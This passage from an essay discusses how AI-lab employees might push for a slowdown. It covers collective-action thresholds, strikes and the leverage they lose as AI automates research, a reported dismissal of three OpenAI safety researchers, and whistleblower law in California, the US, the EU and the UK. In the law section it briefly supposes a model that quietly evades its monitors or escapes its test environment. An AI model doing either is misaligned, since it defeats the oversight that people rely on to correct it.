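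The researcher also thought that staff who spoke out could lose influence over technical decisions, as well as permission to give interviews. Senior managers might come to regard safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them. The researcher preferred to circulate a memo inside the company or post alarming examples of model behaviour where many colleagues would see them.

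The critic accepted that this might be better for people without a public profile, but thought that even 12 respected people at one lab could make the view easier for others to express, perhaps eventually for the lab's leaders. Both could be right about the effect of a few voices, as a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. Suppose 100 employees will each speak out once enough colleagues have. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. All 100 will speak. But if the second person needs two colleagues instead of one, only the first will. Whether a few voices lead many others to speak can therefore depend on small differences between people that nobody can observe beforehand.

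A participant who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague but strong fear of speaking publicly, even when they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI. They suggested looking for things to say that the company would look plainly unjust for firing someone over, so that even the firing would help the cause. That is good advice for people with savings and citizenship, but it is riskier for a foreign engineer on an H-1B visa, who generally has 60 days after losing a job in the United States to find another sponsor, change status or leave.

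Since then, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks have spoken out and kept their jobs. This is evidence that speaking out does employees little harm at Anthropic, whose chief executive says similar things. It is weaker evidence about Google, where a researcher would be contradicting the company's message. The DeepMind researcher's guess about 50 people has not been tested, because the July petitioners never asked anyone to shut down their own employers.

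The critic seems right that the signal matters. Hinton's warnings had been familiar for three years when Coxon resigned, yet the public and Congress paid much more attention once current Anthropic employees confirmed what he had said. But the argument applies only to those who privately want everyone to stop.

### Striking against the work itself

Railway workers who strike for a 5% rise might settle for 4%, since both sides want the trains to run again and are arguing over how to divide the revenue. Engineers who strike against capability work object to the work itself, so higher pay, or any other offer that has them resume it at full speed, gives them nothing they asked for.

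A closer comparison is with miners who refuse to go underground until the owner props up the roof. The owner can end that strike by removing the hazard, and then gets his coal. But nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, so engineers who strike until the work is safe might be out for decades, and managers would have no reason to negotiate. The engineers would do better to demand something the company can deliver, such as outside inspectors, a published stopping condition or a fixed delay. The company could then end the strike by agreeing, but the strikers would have to let some capability work continue.

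Unlike a pay strike, a slowdown strike achieves part of its aim while it lasts. If 300 engineers walk out for 30 days and the company's progress slows by a fifth, the company loses six days' progress even if it concedes nothing. Managers might recover some of that time by relying more on AI or poaching staff, and rivals would lose no time unless their own engineers joined in.

A strike by safety researchers would be less effective than one by pretraining engineers, because the models would keep improving with less supervision. The critic in the 2025 exchange thought politicians would take notice if every alignment researcher resigned at once over the AI race. The DeepMind researcher doubted that a mass resignation would be catastrophic for the companies, because much ordinary product work also involves making models do what people want. A company could present the engineers who do that work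 as its alignment team.

Engineers who are willing to strike need to find each other without exposing themselves too early. They could sign conditional pledges with a trusted third party, each promising to walk out only if, say, 200 colleagues at their company and 200 at a rival promise the same. If too few sign, nobody has to strike and managers never see the names.

### Is the leverage shrinking?

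A strike can hurt a company only if the company needs the strikers' work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

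These figures don't mean that staff have lost 90% of their leverage. If Claude writes nine-tenths of a program and a person has to decide what it should do and check that it works, the project still stops when that person leaves. For a while, automation can make the remaining people more valuable, because each directs far more work than before.

But a company also needs fewer people to keep going, which makes a strike harder to organise. If any employee could fill in for any other, the number needed to stop a project would be:

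strikers needed = total staff − smallest crew that can do the work + 1

If a company has 1,000 employees and its work requires at least 800 of them, 201 strikers can stop the work. If AI reduces the number required to 100, stopping the work takes 901 strikers. Employees aren't interchangeable, so a smaller group could still stop a training run if only its members knew how to manage one. That group might consist largely of senior people with the most equity.

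The earlier financial calculation supports the same conclusion. If AI could do half the strikers' work, a walkout that would have cost $20 billion would cost $10 billion, and managers would accept a $5 billion delay only if they thought the walkout was more than 50% likely. If AI could do three-quarters of the work, the walkout would cost no more than the delay, so managers would have no financial reason to accept the delay even if they were certain that staff would walk out.

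Employees also have leverage as witnesses, because they can tell a regulator, a journalist or Congress what happened inside the company. Their testimony may stay valuable after managers no longer need them to write code, and could become more valuable as fewer people see how the models train their successors. But this leverage will last only as long as someone who is free to talk can see what the models are doing. Staff who want outside inspectors or a conditional slowdown therefore have good reason to ask now.

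### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. In a four-page letter published on 8 October, all three urged OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring and to honour its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

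Each gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said that managers objected to the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had needed access to that inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it never did. The three also wrote that Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

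OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also shared with NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the firings.

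Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research at the time. Redwood had examined the Hugging Face break-in alongside METR. The researchers maintain that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

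Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has to protect its model designs, and staff who want tighter security against theft can hardly object. Disappearing messages would help someone hide a leak, but plenty of people use them for ordinary privacy. They also erase evidence that could clear an innocent person. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by showing an independent investigator what it found. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

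OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The company accused him of leaking. In his account, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, he had shared a document about safety planning with three outside researchers for feedback, and had previously annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said it did not fire him because of the concerns he raised.

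Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the October dismissals are evidence against letting companies regulate themselves. His conclusion is reasonable even if OpenAI's accusations are true. The other safety staff at OpenAI don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, so the cautious ones will probably say less to METR, and METR will learn less about the models.

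None of the three says that OpenAI dismissed them for publicly calling for a slowdown. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July petition with the company's approval. So far it seems much safer for staff to give their opinion of the race publicly than to discuss their employer's models privately with outsiders.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people like an engineer at a frontier AI company in San Francisco who discovers that it skipped a safety test it had publicly promised to run. They offer less protection to a colleague who thinks the company is following all its rules and should still slow down.

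California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to follow the risk plans they publish, so skipping a promised test could break the law. It also forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This helps employees because retaliation is hard to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she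 denies.

But SB 53 leaves many people out. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed its protection. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining engineer like Coxon might not qualify, although an older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities. Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that quietly evades its monitors might not meet that threshold, though extinction clearly would. SB 53 also doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside researchers such as METR.

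No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers, but separate laws cover fields such as finance. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and could report it internally or to the government. Companies could not force them into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far but say it still has gaps.

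Under this bill, an engineer could safely tell a federal agency that a particular model kept escaping its test environment. It is less clear whether the bill would protect someone who told the agency that the whole industry was moving too fast, because a court might not consider that danger specific.

The European Union protects workers who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 this has explicitly included breaches of its AI Act. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could report a company that doesn't. Workers can go to the press if the authorities don't respond in time or the public is in imminent danger. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, is broader in one respect because it can protect a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be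 endangered, even if no one has broken a law. A tribunal would still have to decide whether a 10% chance of extinction makes danger "likely". Workers who go to the press must also meet stricter conditions than those who tell their employer or a regulator.

The US National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in *Eastex v. NLRB* that this can include political appeals, provided they are closely enough connected to people's interests as employees. An engineer who petitions for a slowdown because automated research will eliminate her job therefore has a much better claim than a colleague who signs the same petition to protect humanity. Employees would probably be better protected if they mentioned their own jobs and working conditions as well as the danger to everyone else.

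Even then, the act has serious limits. It doesn't cover supervisors, which probably excludes many of the senior researchers who have spoken out. Employers can permanently replace workers who strike over something other than an unfair labour practice. A strike over a political question that the employer can't settle is unlikely to be protected, which is another reason to direct demands at the company. The act also generally doesn't protect people who refuse some assigned tasks while staying at work and collecting their pay. Engineers who together refuse to build an automated researcher but carry on with everything else may therefore be easier to fire than engineers who walk out.

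The second engineer may get the most help from California's Labor Code, which forbids employers to control their employees' political activities or influence them by threatening dismissal. The state's Supreme Court has interpreted political activities to include campaigning for a cause. Calling on Congress to slow AI down seems to qualify, although no court appears to have ruled on this. The law would not protect the engineer for refusing to train a model or for publishing the company's secrets to support the argument.
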